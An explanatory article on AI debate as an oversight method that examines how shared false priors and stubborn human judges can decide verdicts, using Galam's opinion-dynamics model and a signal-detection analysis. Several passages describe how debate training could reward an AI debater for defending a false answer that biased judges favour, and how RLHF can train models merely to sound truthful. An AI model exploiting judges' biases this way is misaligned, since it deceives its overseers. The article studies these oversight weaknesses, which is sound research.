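# Shared prior beliefs and stubbornness among human judges of AI debates

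## AI debate and what its judges bring to it

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and developers can train the systems by rewarding the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. On some questions, most human judges already hold the same false belief, and the verdict then depends on whether an argument can still change their minds.

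### Why people would judge systems that know more than they do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fine-tune language models. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works only as well as people can judge the answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

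Where a computer can check the answer, no human judge is needed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that if correct answers were available, one would simply train on them. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model replacing the human annotators.) The hard cases are tasks with no answer key, such as summarising very long documents, doing open-ended research or making trade-offs between values. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy" and add that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), human feedback must stay accurate even after AI systems pass expert level if it is to keep shaping them. Researchers call the search for ways to keep it accurate scalable oversight.

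AI debate builds on the observation that people can often judge tasks they cannot do themselves. A person who could not steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one. But some answers have flaws that a person would miss. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the criticism needs a response, and that response needs one too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move was good, but can let two copies of the program finish the game and then count the score.

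### How a debate runs

A woman standing in front of a flat, upright bathroom mirror sees herself down to the hips. She will not see more of herself if she steps back, though most people probably lean towards thinking she will. Light travelling from a point on her body to her eyes strikes the mirror halfway between their heights. If her eyes are 160 cm above the floor and the mirror's lower edge is at 120 cm, she sees down to 80 cm wherever she stands, because 120 is halfway between 80 and 160.

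In an experiment, researchers would assign "yes" to one AI system and "no" to another. Both write opening arguments, usually without seeing each other's. The system with "yes" might say that everyone steps back from a mirror to check their shoes. In the next round, its opponent could reply that her reflection does look smaller from further away, but that the mirror appears to shrink by the same proportion, and then give the halfway argument. After the last round, the judge picks an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Michael and colleagues let the judge question the debaters, state a probability after each round and decide when to stop, but deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round.

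The verdict then becomes a reward. In the 2018 proposal, each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues sample an AI judge eight times per debate and reward each side with its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight give one side 0.75 and the other 0.25. Their debaters are a solver and a critic, with no assigned answers, but the same rule would work for the mirror question. If six of eight human judges still believed after the debate that stepping back helps, the system defending that false answer would receive 0.75 however poor its arguments were, and training would reinforce those arguments.

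Judging debates takes a lot of human time, so Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of them. A model that closely matches the judges will also reproduce their mistakes, so any error the judges share will remain.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let both systems choose their answers, even the same answer, so that neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one system the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they can count how often the judges find the correct one. This difference matters when all the judges hold the same false belief. Assigning sides guarantees that one system defends the truth. But if the systems choose freely, and the false answer beats the true one before these judges more often than not, each system does better with the false answer whatever the other picks, so neither argues for the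 truth.

### The claim about lying, and the judge it needs

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, an opponent with every reason to expose a lie will usually succeed, and both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings but not others.

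The clearest illustration of AI debate is a dispute about prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob objects again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start. More generally, with optimal play by the debaters, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

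The judge in this example may believe anything about the total and still get the verdict right, provided that the last step settles the matter. Debate depends on the judge deciding the disputed step on its merits and letting that decision overturn any earlier belief, but people don't reliably do this. Irving and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In the mirror debate, someone who is sure from years of experience that stepping back works may doubt the rule about where the light strikes. The tendency to judge an argument by prior belief, regardless of its logic, is called belief bias.

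*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could still produce unbiased debates. But a judge who welcomes misleading evidence for a favoured view and refuses to hear what is wrong with it would train debaters to supply more such evidence. Debate may work above some threshold of ability and fail below it, though the essay offers this only as an intuition and doesn't settle whether people are above the threshold.

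Theoretical models can avoid this problem by assuming a better judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple model in which the judge knows the true probability of every possible state of the world and updates correctly on each fact the debaters reveal. Optimal play then leads to the true answer whenever each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, since either debater can lay out all the facts alone. Kovařík and Carey allow that debates outside this model might be so biased that no number of honest arguments would convince the judge. But because the model assumes the judge's starting beliefs are correct, it cannot be used to measure how much wrong ones would affect the outcome.

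### What judges may have in common

A judge's prior is what the judge believes about the answer before reading the debate, and it can be expressed as a probability. Michael and colleagues score each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Suppose a judge starts out 80% sure, wrongly, that stepping back from the mirror helps, and is still 80% sure at the end. The dishonest debater then scores log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32, and the honest one scores log₂ 0.2, or about −2.32, regardless of what either of them wrote.

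Recording judges' prior beliefs also shows whether the debate had any effect, since a judge who ends up right may have been right from the start. Even so, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) noted that evaluations of debate had not accounted for prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had judges choose between two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate.

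A prior is shared when most or all judges lean the same way. Judges can have strong priors without sharing them. Carro and colleagues arranged their groups so that about half the judges began with the correct general belief about a topic and half with the incorrect one, so the two leanings largely offset each other across the group. They did not offset entirely, since only 41.3% of judges picked the correct specific statement before the main debate condition, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance. Adding more judges averages out random errors but not an error they all make, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such systematic error as a weak point of debate.

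Judges may share beliefs about the AI as well as about the question. The evaluators in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) knew that a model was usually but not always right. Such people may fall into automation bias, assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. In a debate between two copies of one model, trust in the model favours neither side unless the judges know or guess which answer it gives when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues therefore describe the ideal judge as someone who has a neutral prior and does not know which side the model favours.

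A judge's taste for a style of argument helps whichever debater uses that style, whereas a belief about the answer helps the same answer every time, so only the belief is a prior in the strict sense. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took AI debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or frame the case early. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, and overall the verdicts moved towards it.

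### Consultancy and hidden texts

Researchers test whether a second debater is worth having by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer and the judge may question it. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues, who introduced this baseline, gave the consultant twice as much space as each debater so that judges in both conditions could read the same amount per round. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces a single expert adviser who tries to mislead them half the time.

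Consultants argue for the correct answer half the time, so always believing the consultant gives a judge 50% accuracy. A judge who ignores the arguments and follows a prior belief is right as often as that belief is correct, in both debate and consultancy. Any gap in accuracy between the two methods must therefore come from judges who were influenced by the arguments. Human judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, and 88% and 78% in those of Khan and colleagues.

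Assigned consultancy is a poor way to study automation bias, however, because the judge never learns which answer the model would choose. Recchia and colleagues therefore use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses. Deferring to the model is then often a good strategy, but it fails on the questions the model gets wrong, which is where oversight matters.

Both of those comparisons between debate and consultancy relied on information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters saw a text that the judge did not. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters' extra knowledge as a stand-in for superior intelligence. In their small demonstration, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with pixels chosen in debate. Michael and colleagues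 used science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters a turn, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. By the end of a debate between human debaters, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

Judges in these debates had not read the story in question, so few began with an opinion about it. The judge's prior lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. This design is good for measuring whether arguments carry information, but it removes the prior beliefs that might distort a verdict on vaccines or mirrors. Michael and colleagues list strong, inaccurate priors among the open problems. Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges. Their debates concern real scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, and the debaters' only advantage is that they are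 capable AI models arguing before non-experts. A judge in such a debate can arrive believing that supersonic aircraft never existed, and will tend to accept more specific falsehoods that fit that belief.

The physicist Serge Galam has a model of public debate in which a collective belief breaks ties between people who disagree. It gives definite answers to two questions about judges who lean the same way. The first is whether their leaning decides the verdict or a good argument can overcome it. The second is how many stubborn judges, people whom no argument moves, would have to hold the opposite view to cancel the leaning if it does decide the verdict. Galam built the model for people who argue with one another, not for judges reading a transcript, and nobody appears to have applied it to AI debate. Its implications for these judges are therefore predictions to check against the experiments.

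## Galam's model: how a shared belief wins a debate, and how many stubborn people stop it

Galam works in sociophysics, which applies methods from statistical physics to social behaviour such as the spread of opinions. *Collective beliefs and individual stubbornness in the dynamics of public debates* (Galam, 2010) treats a public debate as a long series of conversations between two people. Over enough conversations, a belief that only breaks ties can overturn a large majority.

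### Pairs who disagree

Everyone holds one of two opinions, A or B. For the mirror question, A can stand for the true answer, that stepping back makes no difference, and B for the false one, that it helps. In each round, people meet in new random pairs. If the two agree, neither changes. If they disagree, they are tied, and both leave with the same opinion, A with probability k or B with probability 1 − k.

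The number k measures the collective bias. Galam assumes that two people who have heard equally convincing arguments for A and B fall back on the existing beliefs of their culture. At k = 1/2 there is no bias, and at k = 0 every tie goes to B. *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (Galam, 2020) gives the example of a group that cannot decide about a reform and so keeps things as they are. The same group, unable to decide between an old high-tech product and a new one, might choose the new one. Its members would think they had chosen by chance. In the mirror case, years of stepping back from mirrors would presumably put k below 1/2.

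Let p be the share of people who hold A, and p′ the share one round later. A random pair consists of two A supporters with probability p², and of two people who disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A fraction k of the disagreeing pairs settles on A, so

p′ = p² + 2kp(1 − p) = (1 − 2k)p² + 2kp.

Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 people hold A and that k = 0.30, a value Galam uses in a worked example. On average, 320 of the 500 pairs consist of two A supporters, 20 of two B supporters, and 160 of one of each. Of the 160 mixed pairs, 48 settle on A and 112 on B. A now has 640 + 96 = 736 supporters, 64 fewer than before. Support for A falls to 37% after five rounds and 20% after seven. A majority of 60% disappears sooner, falling to about 50% after one round and 40% after two.

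Subtracting p from both sides of the equation gives the change in a single round, −(1 − 2k)p(1 − p). If k is below 1/2, this change is negative unless everyone already agrees, so A eventually loses any majority short of 100%. At k = 0.30, A loses 6.4 percentage points in a round that starts at 80% and 10 points, the largest possible loss, in a round that starts at 50%. Starting from 99%, A loses its majority in 14 rounds.

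An attractor is the level of support to which repeated rounds lead. In this simplest version of the model, the attractor is 0% when k is below 1/2 and 100% when k is above 1/2, whatever the starting level. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019), in *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics*, proved this for the case where every tie goes the same way. Any fixed share of people who hold the favoured opinion, however small, will almost certainly convert the rest of a large population. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with the population's size.

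A weak bias can take many rounds to overturn a majority. At k = 0.48, an opinion with 65% support keeps its majority for 15 rounds, which Galam considers too slow for a real public debate. At k = 0.40, the same majority is gone after four rounds. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so anyone applying it has to estimate how often people talk about the subject.

The assumption that every disagreement ends with one person giving in may seem unrealistic, but it affects only how fast support moves, not where it ends up. If half the disagreeing pairs parted without either person changing their mind, each round would shift support half as far, and support would still reach the same attractor.

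### People who never change their minds

Everyone so far has been a floater, Galam's word for a person who can change opinion in discussion. The model also allows for stubborn people, whom Galam calls inflexibles. Let a be the share of the whole population that holds A stubbornly, and b the share that holds B stubbornly. Opinions can change only in pairs who disagree, and there are now four kinds of these pairs.

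| Pair | Share of all pairs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A floater, B floater | 2(p − a)(1 − p − b) | Both hold A with probability k, otherwise both hold B |
| A stubborn, B floater | 2a(1 − p − b) | Both hold A with probability k, otherwise nothing changes |
| A floater, B stubborn | 2b(p − a) | Both hold B with probability 1 − k, otherwise nothing changes |
| A stubborn, B stubborn | 2ab | Nothing changes |

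Stubborn people are no more persuasive than floaters. When a stubborn A supporter meets a floater who holds B, the floater still switches only with probability k. Stubborn supporters help their side because they never switch, so they can argue for it again in the next round.

To find the new equation, count the people who would have switched if they had been floaters. A stubborn A supporter meets someone who holds B with probability 1 − p, and the tie goes to B with probability 1 − k. So a(1 − k)(1 − p) of the population stays with A when it would otherwise have left. By the same reasoning, bkp stays with B. Adding those who stay with A and subtracting those who stay with B gives

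p′ = (1 − 2k)p² + 2kp + a(1 − k)(1 − p) − bkp.

The offset threshold is the share of stubborn supporters that the disfavoured opinion needs to end at half the population. Setting both p and p′ to 1/2 and solving for a gives

a = (1 − 2k + 2bk) / (2(1 − k)).

If k = 0.30, the population is evenly split and nobody on B's side is stubborn, the bias would reduce A's share by ten points in the next round if all of A's supporters were floaters. Half of A's stubborn supporters meet someone who holds B, and a floater would have switched to B in 70% of those meetings. The stubborn group therefore prevents a loss equal to 35% of its own size. To prevent the whole ten-point loss, it must make up 10/0.35, or about 29%, of the population, which is 57% of A's supporters.

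The table gives the threshold for several values of k. In the middle column, nobody is stubborn for B, and in the last two, 10% and 20% of the population are.

| Collective bias k | No stubborn B supporters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 9% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures follow the main formulas in Galam's paper. One of the paper's captions omits a subtraction and gives the threshold as 1/(2 − 2k), which would be 71% at k = 0.30.

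It takes a noticeable number of stubborn people to cancel even a slight bias. At k = 0.45, where A wins 45% of ties, 9% of the population must be stubborn. The threshold rises more slowly once the bias is strong, and it reaches 50% when A never wins a tie. No floater can then join A, so A can hold half the population only if that half is stubborn.

If nobody is stubborn for B, A's final support is proportional to its stubborn share, a, until that support reaches 100%. The attractor is a(1 − k)/(1 − 2k), which equals 1.75a when k = 0.30. At that value of k, a stubborn share of 10% gives A a final support of 17.5%, and a share of 40% gives it 70%. When the stubborn share reaches 57%, twice the offset threshold, everyone ends up supporting A.

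These are final levels, and support can take many rounds to reach them. With k = 0.30 and A's stubborn share at the 29% threshold, support for A falls from 80% to 68% in five rounds. If A starts with only its stubborn supporters, its support rises to 45% in the same time. Support is moving toward 50% in both cases, but an observer who stopped then would call the first a clear win for A and the second a narrow loss.

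### When both sides are stubborn

A share b of stubborn B supporters raises the threshold for A by bk/(1 − k). They matter only when a tie would have gone to A, so they raise the threshold most when the bias is weak. At k = 0.45, every ten points of stubborn support for B raise it by about eight points. At k = 0.20, they raise it by only 2.5 points, since B would have won most of those ties anyway.

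Without bias, final support for A depends only on the shares of people who are stubborn for A (a) and for B (b), and equals a/(a + b). In Galam's example, 10% of people are stubborn for A and 20% for B. A starts with 70% support, loses its majority after five rounds, and ends up with a third of the population.

If both sides are equally stubborn, the side favored by the shared belief still wins. When support is evenly split between A and B, and a share s of the population is stubborn on each side, A's support changes by −(1 − 2k)(1 − 2s)/4 in the next round. For k below 1/2, this is a loss for A unless everyone is stubborn. At k = 0.30 and s = 0.20, A loses six percentage points in that round, and its support can only settle below half.

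Equal numbers of stubborn people on each side do change the margin. With k = 0.30 and no stubborn people, support for A falls to zero. It ends at 16% if 10% of the population is stubborn on each side, at 29% if 20% is, and at 45% if 40% is. A group with many stubborn people on both sides can therefore look almost evenly divided even though its floaters are strongly biased, here breaking 70% of their ties in favour of B.

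For A to reach half, its stubborn supporters must outnumber B's by (1 − 2k)(1 − 2b)/(2(1 − k)) of the population. At k = 0.30, that surplus is 29 points if B has no stubborn supporters and 17 points if it has 20%. In the second case A needs more stubborn supporters in total, but a smaller surplus, because there are fewer floaters for the bias to act on.

### Groups of three, four and more

Pairs give a shared belief as much power as it can have, because any disagreement between two people is a tie. In larger groups, Galam assumes that the majority converts the minority, and k matters only when the group splits evenly. Three people can never split evenly, so k drops out of the equation:

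p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If A starts with more than 50% support, it now spreads until everyone holds it, and if it starts with less, it disappears. The 50% mark is a tipping point, a level from which support moves away in either direction.

Groups of four can tie, but only when they split two against two:

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)².

The bias moves the tipping point, the share of support A must start above to win, from about 23% if every tie goes to A to about 77% if every tie goes to B. At k = 0.30 the tipping point is near 64%, so a 60% majority still loses. An 80% majority grows to 87% after one round in groups of four, whereas it would fall to 37% after five rounds in pairs.

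In *The Trump Phenomenon*, Galam (2016) calculates how one round changes support for an opinion that starts at 55%. If every tie goes against the opinion, support falls to 30% in pairs, 39% in groups of four and 44% in groups of six. In groups of three and five, whose odd size rules out ties, it rises to between 57% and 60%.

As even-sized groups get larger, ties become rarer and the bias weakens. Gärtner and Zehmakan proved that the disfavoured opinion's tipping point falls as even group size increases, for example from 77% in groups of four to 65% in groups of six. In *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion*, Galam (2008) puts it at about 53% in groups of twenty. He argues that groups this large hardly matter because people talk in small groups, and larger gatherings split into smaller conversations.

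In real life, people talk in groups of different sizes, and the results depend on the mix. Suppose equal shares of the population are alone, in pairs, in threes and in fours, and that every tie goes to B. Galam's 2016 paper puts A's tipping point at about 85%. Adding groups of five in equal proportion lowers it to 72%. With 80% support, A would lose in the first population and win in the second.

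Stubborn people can win without help from ties. In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) found that stubborn supporters on only one side shift the tipping point. For groups of three, the equation in Galam's 2020 paper implies that the tipping point for A falls from 50% to about 44% when 10% of the population is stubborn for A. When more than about 17% is stubborn for A, the tipping point disappears and A wins over the whole population, whatever its initial support.

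In groups of four with k = 0.30, the same paper's equation gives about 19% as the share of stubborn people needed to cancel the bias, compared with 29% in pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in pairs the stubborn group pulls support to 50% from any starting point, while in groups of four it moves the tipping point to 50%, so whichever opinion starts with a majority wins.

### How well the evidence supports the model

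Most of the evidence Galam offers is election forecasts. The 2010 paper reports one success, a 2005 forecast that France would reject the proposed European constitution, made several months before the vote and against all the polls. The Trump Phenomenon adds the Brexit vote, based on a 2004 warning that open debate would turn even a huge majority for the European Union into a majority against it. The warning concerned "most of the involved countries" and set no date, so it is a weaker test than a forecast of a particular vote.

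Galam's explanation of Donald Trump's rise in 2016 depends on a change in k. He argued in the 2016 paper that Trump's shocking statements first cost him supporters but also awakened dormant prejudices, and that k jumped from 0 to 1 in his favour. In the same paper, Galam described beliefs and prejudices as fixed during a public debate because they take years or decades to change. Both claims can hold if a campaign changes which belief people fall back on without changing the beliefs themselves. But a forecaster who can decide mid-campaign that k has switched from one extreme to the other can explain almost any result. Galam wrote before the election that a Trump victory would not be definite proof of the model.

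In his next forecast, in 2020, Galam wrongly predicted that Trump would be re-elected. He published the prediction after the election with an explanation of the error. A referee objected that the values of k and of the stubborn shares came from personal impressions. Galam replied that there were no data to estimate them from, and blamed the error on having given Trump slightly more stubborn supporters than Biden when the reverse was true.

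This defence is plausible, but it shows that a close election is a weak test of the model. One of Galam's examples uses groups of four, k = 0.51 and a stubborn share of 30% for A. A ends with 51% and wins if B's stubborn share is also 30%, but ends with 49% and loses if B's share is 31%. Nobody could estimate the stubborn share of an electorate to within one percentage point, so in such a race the model fits either outcome.

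The only evidence about actual pairs comes from married couples. In *The Galam Model of Minority Opinion Spreading and the Marriage Gap*, Kułakowski and Nawojczyk (2008) asked whether conversations between spouses could explain why married and unmarried people differed in a poll from the 2004 American presidential race. Married people preferred George W. Bush, but unmarried men preferred John Kerry by 65% to 32%, and unmarried women by 59% to 38%.

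They assumed that married people started out with the same preferences as unmarried people, that spouses were matched at random, and that every couple who disagreed ended up voting for Bush. Under these assumptions, both spouses initially prefer Bush in 12% of couples and disagree in 44%, which gives Bush 56% of married voters and Kerry 38%. In the poll, Bush led 56% to 40% among married women and 59% to 39% among married men.

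The match is impressive for a one-line calculation, but it requires k = 1. With a still strong bias of k = 0.80, the same calculation gives a tie at 47% each. The calculation also ignores that people tend to marry someone who already shares their politics, which would leave fewer disagreements where the bias could matter. And married voters may differ from unmarried ones in age, income or religion, any of which could produce the gap without any discussion between spouses. Galam has described the study as corroborating the model. Kułakowski and Nawojczyk conclude only that the mechanism "is not excluded by the presented data", and their figures can't support a stronger conclusion.

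Even accurate forecasts would not prove the tie-breaking rule, because other rules can produce the same results. Galam made this point in *Local dynamics vs. social mechanisms* (2005), where he fit a family of two-opinion models into one mathematical scheme and concluded that the models' results don't show whether their psychological assumptions are valid.

The lack of evidence is common in the field. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in their review *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, observed that physicists often turned social mechanisms they found reasonable into mathematical rules without consulting sociological studies. Vazquez (2022), in *Modeling and analysis of social phenomena*, still found many models and few solid observations or experiments. Psychologists, however, have long studied in the laboratory how people revise their answers after hearing from others (Moussaïd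 and colleagues, 2013, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*). A similar experiment could measure k by pairing people who disagree, letting them talk, and counting how often each opinion prevails.

Galam cautions in the 2010 paper that the model tries to capture part of reality and "is not the reality". He also acknowledges that people do not talk only in pairs, and that the disfavoured side, which has no chance in pairs, would have one in larger groups.

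### What the model leaves out

Galam's model mixes people at random before every round, but real people mostly talk to those around them. Tessone, Toral and colleagues (2004) raised this objection in *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading* and gave each person a fixed location instead. When people talk mainly to neighbours, a local majority can protect an opinion that would lose in a well-mixed population.

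Very different populations can also have the same value of k. Galam explains in a 2008 review that an intermediate k may be an average over separate groups, some with k = 1 and some with k = 0. But the average gives the wrong result if the groups don't mix. Suppose 70% of people are in a community where every tie goes to B, and 30% are in one where every tie goes to A. If the members of each community talk only to each other, A ends with 30% of the whole population. If everyone mixes and k = 0.30, A ends with no support. Likewise, a value near 1/2 could describe people with no leaning, or two equally large camps with strong and opposite leanings, like the judges whom Carro and colleagues recruited. When everyone is counted together, only a shared belief moves k far from 1/2.

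The shares of stubborn people may change over time. Cheon and Galam (2018), in *Dynamical Galam model*, allowed for this and found that support could then rise and fall in cycles instead of settling. An offset threshold calculated from today's shares would be of little use in such a population.

*Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025) extends the model by combining the collective bias with contrarians, who take the opposite side to whatever their group has just decided. In pairs, contrarians have much the same effect as equal stubbornness on both sides. As long as they are a minority, they bring the result closer to 50% without changing the winner. If k = 0.30 and 10% of people are contrarians, A ends at about 22% instead of zero. In groups of four, a small share of contrarians can also remove the tipping point, so that the initial majority no longer matters.

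In *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), Galam lets the chance of contrary behaviour depend on whether a group of three was unanimous or split two to one. When the two probabilities add up to more than a third but less than five thirds, support ends at 50% wherever it began. Groups of three cannot tie, so there is no collective bias. Both papers widen the range of behaviour the equations can describe, but neither supplies the measurements of k that Galam found missing in 2020.

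For judging AI debates, the model's most serious omission is that it does not specify whether A or B is the right answer. The 2010 paper applies the model to whether people cause global warming. Galam supposes that most of the public already believes human activity harms the environment, and illustrates this with k = 0.70 in favour of a human cause. The other side would then need 29% of the population to be stubborn, even if nobody was stubborn in favour of a human cause. The calculation would be the same if people did not cause global warming.

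Evidence can affect the model only by changing who is stubborn. Galam suggests that some people become stubborn because they accept a claim that science has settled the question, and that new findings can turn them back into floaters. Being convinced by evidence and refusing to listen to it have the same effect on the equations. Floaters respond only to the number of people on each side and the shared belief. If one person gives the halfway argument about the mirror and the other just insists that stepping back works, the pair is still tied, and k is still 0.30.

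## When a prior decides the verdict of a single judge

People in Galam's model meet new partners every round, whereas the judge of an AI debate usually reads one transcript and gives one verdict. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used a single judge per debate. A prior can still decide that judge's verdict, but through a different mechanism, and the numbers from Galam's pair model don't apply.

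### What Galam's terms could stand for

Galam's rule applies to people who have heard equally convincing arguments, so a transcript whose arguments balance is a better counterpart of a tie than the two debaters are. In that case, k is the probability that the judge picks A after reading the transcript. The debaters argue for A and B, but neither is there to be persuaded, and treating them as one of Galam's pairs would make every debate a tie and let k decide every verdict. One side usually argues better, so how often ties occur is an empirical question. Kovařík and Carey break ties at random in their formal debates, which amounts to assuming that k is 1/2.

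Rounds in Galam's model are harder to match to rounds in a debate. In the model, the shared belief acts again on every new disagreement, so even k = 0.45 eventually removes A from a population of floaters. A round of debate is another exchange between the same two debaters, and the judge gives only one verdict. If k is 0.45, A wins 45% of balanced debates, and that share doesn't shrink from one debate to the next because the judges don't influence one another.

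Training could bring the repetition back. When AI systems choose their own answers, B needs to win only 55% of balanced debates to replace A, so a slight leaning becomes complete even if the judges never talk to each other.

For a single judge, stubbornness is best treated as a very strong prior. Martins and Galam (2012), in *The building up of individual inflexibility in opinion dynamics*, redefine an inflexible as someone whose opinion is so strong that changing it takes many encounters. They build on *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (2007), in which each person makes a yes-or-no choice based on a hidden degree of certainty, and seeing someone else's choice shifts that certainty by a fixed step. In most of Martins and Galam's simulations, an inflexible person starts about fifty steps away from switching. In a debate, the steps are arguments, and some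 move the judge further than others. The same judge may therefore hold firm in a weak debate and be open to persuasion in a strong one, which Galam's fixed shares of stubborn people don't allow. The offset threshold is a share of a group, so it has no counterpart for a single judge.

### Adding the arguments to the prior

The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simple addition:

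log-odds after the debate = prior log-odds + weight of the arguments.

Kovařík and Carey derive this for debates whose arguments are independent pieces of evidence. An argument's weight depends on how much more likely the fact it reveals would be if the answer were true than if it were false. Arguments for the other side have negative weight, and an argument that only rephrases an earlier point should add nothing.

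A judge who thinks it 70% likely that stepping back from the mirror helps starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favour of the truth. Suppose the halfway argument should multiply those odds by 4, and the remark that everyone steps back to check their shoes should halve them. The odds become 6 to 7, or 46%, and the judge picks the false answer. The exchange favoured the honest debater by two to one, so a neutral judge would have ended up 67% sure of the truth.

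To calculate a judge's accuracy across many debates, we need to allow for debates that mislead. Signal detection theory treats the judge's overall impression of a debate as a number x that varies from debate to debate. Suppose x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 when A is true and on −d′/2 when B is true. The distance between the centres is the sensitivity d′, which measures how well the judge can tell the true side from the false side using the debate alone. At any x, the logarithm of the ratio of the first curve's height to the second's is d′x, which is the weight the judge should give the impression.

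Let L be the judge's prior log-odds in favour of the truth, and call the true answer A. The verdict is right when L + d′x is above zero, that is, when x is above −L/d′. Since x is centred on d′/2, this happens with probability

accuracy = Φ(d′/2 + L/d′),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, meaning that Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Kovařík and Carey suggested studying biased judges in much this way, by giving the judge a wrong prior and leaving the updating correct.

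### How informative a debate must be

The table gives the calculated accuracy of a neutral judge and of judges with a 70:30 prior. The last column shows accuracy when the prior is right on 70% of questions.

| Sensitivity d′ | Neutral judge | 70:30 prior, right | 70:30 prior, wrong | 70:30 prior, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 97% | 7% | 70% |
| 1 | 69% | 91% | 36% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 72% | 86% |
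| 3 | 93% | 96% | 89% | 94% |

At d′ = 0.5, the prior almost entirely decides the verdict. A judge who starts out wrong stays wrong 93% of the time, even though a 70:30 prior is not a strong conviction. The gap in accuracy between judges who start out right and those who start out wrong is 90 percentage points at d′ = 0.5, and shrinks to about 20 at d′ = 2 and 7 at d′ = 3.

Judges who start out right are slightly less accurate at d′ = 1 than at d′ = 0.5, because a very weak debate almost never changes their minds, while a somewhat better one occasionally leads them to the wrong answer. Their accuracy falls to a minimum of 90% and then rises as d′ increases further.

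A judge who starts out wrong becomes more likely to be right than wrong once d′²/2, the average weight of the arguments, exceeds the size of the prior log-odds. For a 70:30 prior, this requires a d′ of 1.30, at which a neutral judge would be right 74% of the time. The neutral judge's accuracy would have to be 85% for a 90:10 prior and 94% for a 99:1 prior. If systems choose their own answers, training with such judges favors the false answer until the debate reaches this threshold, and the true answer beyond it.

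The experiments with hidden stories give some idea of how sensitive judges are in real debates. Most judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began close to 50%, so their accuracy can be converted into sensitivity. Their 84% accuracy with debate corresponds to a d′ of about 2.0, and their 74% with consultancy to about 1.3. For judges who read equally informative material but start with a 70:30 prior favouring the wrong answer, the formula predicts 72% accuracy with debate and 49% with consultancy. If the prior favours the right answer, it predicts 92% and 90%. On this calculation, a second debater helps judges far more when they start out wrong. But the debaters in the study could back their claims with verified quotations, and a debate about vaccines or mirrors may well be less informative.

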